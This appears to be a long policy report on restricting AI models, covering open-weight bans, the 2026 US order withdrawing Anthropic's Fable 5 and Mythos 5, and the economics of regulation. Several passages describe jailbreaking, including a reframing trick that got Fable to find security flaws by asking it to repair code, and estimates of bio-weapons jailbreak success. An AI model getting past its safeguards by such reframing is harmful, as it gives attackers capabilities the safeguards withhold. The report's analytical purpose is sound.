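Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, gives more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tested Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon in November and estimated that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 6.2% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, a persistent attacker who made 20 would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer's main advantage is that it can detect repeated attempts and close the account before one succeeds.

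Theft is a more serious problem for the safety case. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could run it without monitoring, much as anyone can run an open-weight model, though fewer people would have the copy if the thief kept it secret. Restricting open-weight models would not reduce this risk, which depends on how well developers protect their computers.

### Would a national restriction reduce the risk?

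If Congress banned Kimi K3.1 Pro, copies would remain in other countries, and attackers there could still use them against American targets. An American criminal already planning to break into a company's network would have little reason to obey the ban.

A ban could still make the model harder to run. Like K3, it is too large for most users' own machines, so keeping it off American cloud services would inconvenience attackers who depend on those services. Khawam has this kind of chokepoint in mind. But attackers could move to a foreign cloud company or use a smaller model that runs on their own machines. Gomes notes that developers increasingly publish small models with instructions for running them locally.

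Gomes also argues that restrictions can make matters worse. If governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, people may turn to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation, where officials would see less of what users are doing.

Gomes supports this with indirect data. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisation suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade rules about AI, but neither concerns open weights. They also leave out the people who obeyed, so they can't show whether evasion outweighed the benefits of the rules.

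Another weakness of the argument is that officials already can't see who runs open-weight models on private machines, so banning the models would deprive the government of little information about them. The government would lose more information about users who now run the models through American cloud companies. Gomes would rather build checks into AI chips, so that governments could verify how people use the chips without restricting the weights. Most chips already in use would lack such checks for years.

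Also in Lawfare, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. This article and Khawam's are legal and policy analysis, which can show where enforcement would be difficult. Estimating how much misuse a ban would prevent would require data on attackers' behaviour, which nobody has much of.

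### China's own debate

American restrictions on Chinese models would matter less if China stopped publishing its best ones. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes the practice of publishing them partly to low training costs, a desire for international prestige and a wish to undercut American companies that sell access to closed models. Some of these reasons could weaken as Chinese companies catch up, since a company with the world's best model could charge a high price for it.

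Chinese officials have their own security concerns. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping used a July speech both to encourage open source and to call for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release.

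*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute on 1 October, predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not remain freely downloadable. Later that month Beijing announced draft export controls. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw them as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights.

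Export controls could not withdraw models like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can already download. But if officials treated publishing weights as an export, developers might need permission to release new models.

Observers had expected China to crack down on open-weight models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Chinese companies kept publishing them (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after the draft controls came out. If China does close its best models, new open-weight models will be weaker, or more of them will be American, but everyone will keep the copies they have.

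### What a ban, testing, delay or safer training could achieve

A ban on publishing weights would stop American developers who obeyed it from releasing dangerous models. It would also stop them from releasing harmless ones, which would hurt the people who use them. It would not directly affect Moonshot or Zhipu, which publish the open-weight models that worry officials most.

If restrictions depended on capability tests, harmless models could still be released. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that governments could test even some foreign models. The testers reported their results after Moonshot had launched K3 on its own service but before it published the weights. But they had time for only a few tests, and they could not have stopped the release. Testers would also need to modify a model as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because its safeguards may not last long after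 publication. If they passed a dangerous model by mistake, its weights could not be recalled once published.

Delayed release would give defenders more time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, a middle course between open and closed models. Open-weight models now lag in hacking by four to seven months, and a mandatory three-month wait would extend that to roughly seven to ten if every leading developer observed it. Defenders could use the time to find and repair flaws, as they did in Project Glasswing. Moonshot promised a gap of 11 days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and releasing its weights, which is too short for much of that work. A few extra months would help less against a biological attack, because defenders would not know which disease to prepare for.

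Safer training would change the model itself, so every copy would have the protection. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. UK AISI still found the model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Both accounts can be true, because attacking a network also requires planning and the use of known weaknesses. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skills, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the model for its customers.

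Dangerous biology is more specialised, so developers may be able to leave it out of a model. SecureBio has supplied AI companies with lists of dangerous topics to filter from their training data. In his July statement, Amodei also cited research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which aims to keep hazardous knowledge in a separate part of a model that the developer can remove. A determined group could try to train the knowledge back in, but it would first have to find the material and understand enough biology to choose it well.

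## What happens when the restricted model is a closed one?

A government that wants a closed model withdrawn has only one company to persuade or compel. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic had warned about dangerous AI far more often than OpenAI, and had already withheld an earlier model from general release. Within two weeks the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release.

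### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 other American software companies joined in consultation with US security agencies.

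Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and defenders needed "a head start". According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

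The partners could repair their products before attackers had a comparable tool, which also protected their users. Some partners gained a commercial advantage too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access to Mythos that most of their smaller competitors lacked. AWS offered the model to approved cloud customers from the first day. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) advertised the model's skill at programming and complex reasoning as well as security.

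This advantage didn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes its hacking abilities as comparable. The Next Web also reports that members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement. Anthropic has since opened the programme to applications, and its Glasswing page (2026) offers security teams three levels of access.

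### The government's resistance to wider access

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, bringing the total to roughly 120. According to The Next Web, the White House objected because officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the newcomers without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* attributes the doubts about computing power to David Sacks and other officials. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

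The fear of misuse was a safety argument, but the worry about computing power was about rationing, since acting on it would have made private defenders wait so that government agencies got better service.

The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said it cut the company off quickly when the government asked.

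Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic released its next models. Officials therefore distrusted the company before anyone told them about a fault in Fable 5.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against hacking requests and went on general sale. Only trusted Glasswing partners could use Mythos. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable refused to look for security flaws in a program but agreed to repair the program, which required finding the flaws.

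Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on Thursday 11 June. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else and was worried about every leading developer's models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another such source, who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Jassy does not ask for export controls in either account.

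Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Some of the officials' complaints had little to do with security. Officials resented Anthropic's choice of an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". One source thought the dispute might be mainly about the company's attitude.

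The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, and checking direct customers would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many businesses build a model into their own software, so their foreign staff may use it without logging in to Anthropic's service. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to cut off everyone.

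### Who pressed for and against the order

The table draws on Herrera and Nolan, Kahn, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Actor | What it did | Its stake |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Pressed for emergency export controls before Fable's release | Uses Mythos in its own work |
| Amazon | Told senior officials about the jailbreak | Has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models |
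| At least five unnamed companies | Called senior officials with concerns | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Argued that the jailbreak was minor; sent technical staff to Washington | Had lost its two best products |
| About 100 security professionals | Signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the order | Need capable models for defensive work |

Amazon stood to lose from an order that damaged Anthropic, although it also develops its own models. It told reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it doesn't discuss the details. Without the names of the other five companies, outsiders can't tell whether they were worried customers, competitors of Anthropic, or both.

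Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt defenders while Chinese models were improving. Some signatories worked for Google and Nvidia, both Glasswing partners.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order applied to foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

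It is also unclear whether letting someone use Fable counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

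The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, a danger Anthropic itself had often described. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer the machine-readable form of ordinary software, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that form. The administration had also weakened its position by withdrawing the AI diffusion framework, which would have created a control category for model weights.

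Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking for his evidence. They also asked whether he had judged other developers' models by the same standard and whether the department had followed the interagency process for emerging technologies. In July its under-secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

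Anthropic had called for the government to have a similar power. On 11 June, the day before the order, Amodei published an essay proposing mandatory tests for the most powerful models and government authority to block those that posed unacceptable risks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

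### How much risk had Amazon found?

Anthropic tried Amazon's examples on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris and the open letter's signatories also thought other models could do the same work.

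This jailbreak therefore probably added very little risk. Officials could still reasonably ask whether something worse might get past the model's safeguards if a simple change of wording could. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It had also said that someone would probably find one eventually.

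An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not threaten national security in the same way. That is a reason to examine the whole model carefully, but Amazon's finding did not show anyone using the abilities that set Mythos apart.

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again, and that their foreign employees and Anthropic's could too. The controls on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

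Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic reported that the classifier worked in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. The service passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the change probably did little to hinder attackers.

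Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The draft covers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability, but perhaps high on how easily others could obtain it.

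*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, took the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models remained available. Their availability may have influenced officials, but officials also got a new safeguard and promises of earlier access. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He had not published a standard that other developers could use to tell whether their models would pass.

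### What the order cost

Anthropic lost its two best models for nearly three weeks while preparing to go public. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that Anthropic had aligned its policy proposals with Washington's aims, including tighter chip controls on China, and still got no exemption.

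Customers had to find every product and automated task that relied on Fable and move it to another model. Businesses with foreign staff also had to consider whether another order might force them to switch again. American security teams on the approved list regained Mythos 5 on or soon after 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

The order affected other American developers less directly. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their most advanced models worldwide. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank considered the order bad news for American technology firms unless it was temporary. It soon ended, but foreign customers now knew that the US government could cut off their access within hours.

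### The limits on GPT-5.6

In late June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. The Information reports that in a memo the next day he said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and described the arrangement as the quickest way to achieve that.

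The administration requested this rather than ordering it, and did so before GPT-5.6 was on sale, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product from paying customers. But Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree. A person familiar with the June order had told Axios that it created "a de-facto licensing regime". Axios also reported that OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

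Anthropic had chosen its first Mythos partners and consulted the government, but officials were to approve each early customer for GPT-5.6. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 before its competitors therefore had reason to stay on good terms with the administration as well as with OpenAI.

### Did Anthropic's warnings bring on the order?

The Financial Times counted words in official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives in 2026. It found that 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI (*How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, 2026, republished by Ars Technica). Some technologists blamed the order on Anthropic's repeated warnings, particularly about Mythos.

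The count is good evidence that Anthropic talked about these subjects more, but it doesn't show what the company said about them, since a sentence opposing a restriction could count as much as one requesting it. Events may also explain some of the difference. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic could hardly contest that label without writing about risk. If the count included Anthropic's statements on the June order, it would also partly measure the order's effect.

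A word count also can't show which statements officials read or whether those statements changed their minds, though there is some other evidence that they did. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release, and officials treated Mythos as the threshold for a national security threat. Anthropic's warnings probably made a minor jailbreak look more alarming.

But officials had other sources. The NSA had used Mythos, and British government testers had confirmed much of its hacking ability. The dispute over the Korean telecoms company and the calls from Amazon and other companies also came before the order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* accepts that Anthropic's warnings may have invited the order, but sees the order mainly as an attempt to bring a powerful technology under state control.

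OpenAI's experience partly tests the claim. The government limited its next model even though OpenAI had written about risk far less often than Anthropic. But Anthropic's warnings may also have influenced how officials approached OpenAI.

### Europe's reaction and the search for alternatives

The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the Commission said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens. It also said the models offered significant benefits for cyberdefence but raised serious security concerns. In the same article, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to the US government's purpose, because they cut off allied governments just when those governments needed the models for defence.

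*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) asked whether the country was ready to be cut out of the latest technology. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for allies. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

A European customer that switched to OpenAI or Google would still have had an American supplier, and the limits on GPT-5.6 soon showed that the administration would intervene there too. An open-weight model offered more independence. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to consider open models they could own, or else avoid depending on the newest closed ones.

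Chinese developers were well placed to benefit because they published many of the best open-weight models, and these were cheap. Sureka, summarising a Financial Times report, puts the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at roughly one-sixtieth of Anthropic's. Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that the order drew the world's attention to the Chinese models. A month later, Washington considered restricting those too.

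There is little evidence of how many customers switched. Sureka reports that in early June, before the order, Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Happe and colleagues caution that OpenRouter's figures leave out people who buy directly from a developer, which may make Chinese models look more popular than they are. Many of Anthropic's customers could have used Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, so Anthropic may have kept much of their business.

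## Who gains and who loses when access is restricted?

The June order against Anthropic gave its customers a reason to try Chinese open-weight models. A ban on those models would send some of their users to Anthropic and other closed developers. Access restrictions often shift business from one company to another in this way, and they also leave some users paying more or going without access. Those losses can be worth accepting if a restriction prevents enough harm.

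### Why a company might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. He wrote that an industry can get four things from a government: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Established companies would usually rather have control over entry than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. People can't vote on each rule separately, so they have to leave such decisions to representatives.

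Stigler's main example was the limits that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where trains made longer journeys (on which trucks competed less), and where roads were better. The result for roads suggests that legislators also wanted to protect weak roads, so private interests explain only part of the rules.

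In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's theory to AI and argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench large companies. He prefers general law, such as the rules on fraud and compensation for harm. But the large companies disagree about open weights, so no single rule could suit the whole industry.

A company can profit even from a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising competitors' costs with cutting prices to drive them out of business. Cutting prices loses money at first and may never pay off, but raising competitors' costs is profitable immediately, even if they stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

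Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. A rule raises the small companies' marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, by an amount *c*. They supply less, and the market price rises. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the price rises by roughly:

price rise = *c* ÷ (1 + *D* ÷ (*S* × (1 − *m*)))

*D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, *S* is the percentage by which small companies increase supply in response to the same rise, and *m* is the dominant company's market share. If *D* is 1, *S* is 2 and *m* is one half, a rule that adds $1 to the small companies' costs raises the price by 50 cents. The dominant company profits if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If buyers cut their purchases more sharply and *D* is 4, the price rises by only 20 cents.

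Salop and Scheffman did not conclude that every such rule hurts consumers. A standard that makes people value a product more could leave them better off even at a higher price. A good safety test might do this for AI models. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's similar point that drug approval and the 2010 American banking reforms may make people safer, but large companies can bear the costs much more easily than small ones.

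Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how commercial and moral campaigners can want the same rule. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because the closures shut down their legal competitors for the day.

Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care about a rule's details. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because a drinking ban would lose them customers. His other example was a 1977 American law that required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases, even if the station burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of dirty coal did too, because it gave power stations less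 reason to buy cleaner coal.

Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory applies to both sides of the dispute over open weights. Safety campaigners and closed developers could both want limits, while researchers and chip makers could both oppose them. The theory helps explain why a rule passes, but not whether it does any good. For example, bans on Sunday liquor sales may have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers profited from them.

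### A worked example of a ban

Suppose open models serve 50 trillion tokens a year at $3 per million, which equals the cost of running them. Closed models charge $10 per million and cost $4 per million to run. The government then bans open models, and 60% of their use moves to closed models while the rest stops. These numbers are invented to show the method.

| Group | Calculation | Change per year |
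|---|---|---|
| Closed developers | 30 trillion tokens at a profit of $6 per million | Gain of $180 million |
| Users who switch | 30 trillion tokens at an extra $7 per million | Loss of $210 million |
| Users who stop | 20 trillion tokens, each million worth up to $7 more than its old price | Loss of up to $140 million |
| Everyone together | | Loss of $30 million to $170 million |

Users who stop used to pay $3 per million tokens but won't pay $10, so they must value a million tokens at between $3 and $10 and lose up to $7 per million by stopping. If their valuations are spread evenly over that range, together they lose $70 million, which brings the total loss to $100 million.

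Most of what those who switch to closed models lose goes to the closed developers as profit. The remaining $30 million is a loss to the economy as a whole, because closed models in this example take more resources to run.

The ban is worthwhile only if it averts more expected harm than it costs. Expected harm is the damage an event would cause multiplied by its probability. If lawmakers value a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar kept by a user, the ban has to avert $30 million to $170 million of expected harm a year. If they ignore the companies' profit, it has to avert $210 million to $350 million a year.

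A ban would avert $170 million in expected damage from a $100 billion cyberattack if it cut the attack's yearly probability by 0.17 percentage points, or about one chance in 590. Attacks that people could still carry out with foreign copies or closed models don't help justify the ban, because it wouldn't prevent them.

The closed developers gain $180 million whether the ban averts $1 billion of harm or none. The public should want the ban if it averts that harm, even though it also enriches those companies, but not if it averts none. Their gain gives them a reason to lobby for the ban and indicates roughly how much they could afford to spend on it.

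The example leaves out several losses. Closed developers might raise prices once they had less competition. If they already served 100 trillion tokens a year, each extra dollar per million tokens would cost their existing customers up to $100 million a year. Users would also have to pay to adapt their software to a new model, and researchers would lose the weights they study.

### A fixed cost for testing

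Mandatory testing may cost a developer about the same however much it sells. If testing costs $10 million a year, a large developer that sells 100 trillion tokens a year pays 10 cents per million tokens. A small one that sells 2 trillion pays $5 per million, which is more than the price of open models in the example.

Salop and Scheffman's formula is about marginal costs, as was most of the early theory, Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost matters more for whether a company enters or stays in a market than for what it charges. A small developer that has paid for the test has no reason to charge more per token, but it may never earn the money back.

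The large developer could profit from a test that it also has to take, whether or not the test ever finds a dangerous model. If the cost drove out three developers that each sold 2 trillion tokens a year, and 60% of their use moved to the large developer at a profit of $6 per million tokens, the large developer would pay a $10 million fee and gain $21.6 million a year.

Open-weight developers have more difficulty covering the cost of tests, because other companies can host their models and collect the revenue. A university that publishes a model may sell no tokens. The government could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or exempting weaker models. Stigler's theory allows for such help, since he found that small companies often get more from regulation than their market share would suggest. For example, the smallest American oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the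 oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

### What people pay and use

The real price difference is larger than in the example. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used OpenRouter's price and usage data and found that customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones in the summer of 2025. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of advanced science questions.

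Nagle and Yue attribute the low price of open models mainly to competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

In 2025 closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. That has reversed, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026):

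| Measure on OpenRouter | Earlier | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 31% (early December 2025) | 78% |
| Average price per million paid tokens | $0.88 (early January 2026) | $0.14 |

Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending. If that share and the November token share cover the same period, customers pay nearly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

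凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, gives the prices in the table. It also gives OpenRouter's estimate that 28% of the fall in prices came from customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 33% from the reuse of stored input. The prices are averages of what customers paid, so the 84% fall doesn't mean that every model became 84% cheaper.

Open models have also gained share on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they handled 56% of its tokens in August.

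These shares probably overstate how much the whole market depends on open models. People choose services like OpenRouter partly to switch between models easily, and the figures leave out chatbot subscriptions and most direct sales. Counting tokens also gives great weight to AI agents, which send the same files and instructions back to a model at every step. Agents' requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for people's. On the other hand, nobody counts the tokens that companies process on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures "incredibly imprecise".

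### What users save

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users would have paid in 2025 if open models didn't exist. They moved each open model's users to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well, then scaled the result from OpenRouter to the whole market. The extra cost came to between $350 million and $1.23 billion, or 1% to 3.5% of all spending on access to models. This estimate is the closest real counterpart to the $210 million in the worked example.

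The estimate is low partly because few people used open models at the time, and partly because some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, were cheap too. Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter has since grown from about 4% to more than a quarter, so losing them would probably cost much more now. The calculation also assumed that closed models' prices would stay the same, although their developers would have faced less competition.

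In the same paper, Nagle and Yue estimated that users of closed models could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Campaigners may prefer this much larger number, but users weren't making those savings. A ban on open models would have removed the chance to make them later, without adding $24.8 billion to users' costs in 2025.

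Some of the $24.8 billion may never have been available. A company may stay with a closed model because it is more reliable, or because switching would take months, and Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons from habit or ignorance. Their data came from a service that handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter. But the paper's smaller estimate is less helpful to the foundation's case, and the paper leaves out benefits such as fine-tuning and what other developers learn from open models.

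### How investors reacted to restrictions

Share prices can show whom investors expect to gain, if nothing else happens at the same time. Quartz (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% on the first trading day after the June order against Anthropic. This fits the idea that limits on a closed model help open-weight competitors, but NDTV's *Shares of this AI company jumped 33% after Anthropic hit with curbs* mentions two other causes: JPMorgan had raised its target price for the shares from HK$950 to HK$1,400, and Zhipu had announced its GLM-5.2 model.

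Zhipu's shares fell in November after Jensen Huang, who had opposed tough limits on chip sales to China, resigned from Nvidia. China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026) reports that investors also sold shares in MiniMax because they feared tighter controls. The Chinese chip maker Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22%. Investors seem to have expected chip controls to hurt China's model developers and help its chip makers. A US ban on using Chinese models could affect these companies differently than chip controls would.

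### Who gains from which restriction

The table shows the likely commercial effects, before counting any harm that a restriction prevents.

| Restriction | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using Chinese open-weight models | American model developers, open and closed | Businesses that use the models; companies that host them |
| Ban on publishing capable models' weights | Closed developers | Open developers; hosts; researchers; probably chip makers |
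| Mandatory tests with a high fixed cost | Large developers; testing companies | Small developers whose models need the test |
| Action against distillation | Developers whose models others copy | Developers that train on other companies' outputs |
| Chip controls on China | Chinese chip makers; American model developers | Nvidia; Chinese model developers |
| Order against one closed model | Its competitors, open and closed | Its developer, sellers and customers |

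### Closed developers and their investors

Training a model is expensive but serving each extra customer is cheap, so closed developers have a strong reason to want more customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that this pushes the market for the best models towards a monopoly or a few large companies. They thought open models eased that problem but increased the risk of misuse. They also thought concentration could help safety, since companies facing less competition might spend more time on it.

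A ban on open models would help some closed developers more than others. Someone who chose an open model for its price would probably switch to a cheap closed model rather than the best and most expensive one. Google could therefore gain more from Gemini Flash Lite than Anthropic would from its top models. A general ban would also stop Google's and OpenAI's own open-weight releases.

Limits on distillation protect a different interest, closed developers' investment in research. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open developers who copy the results avoid much of that expense. If copying became easy enough, companies might invest less in new models, and users would eventually lose too.

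Investors in OpenAI or Anthropic gain when customers have fewer alternatives, but those who back companies that build on AI models want the models to be cheap. Large funds often hold both kinds of investment. Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in OpenRouter, whose business depends on customers having many models to choose from.

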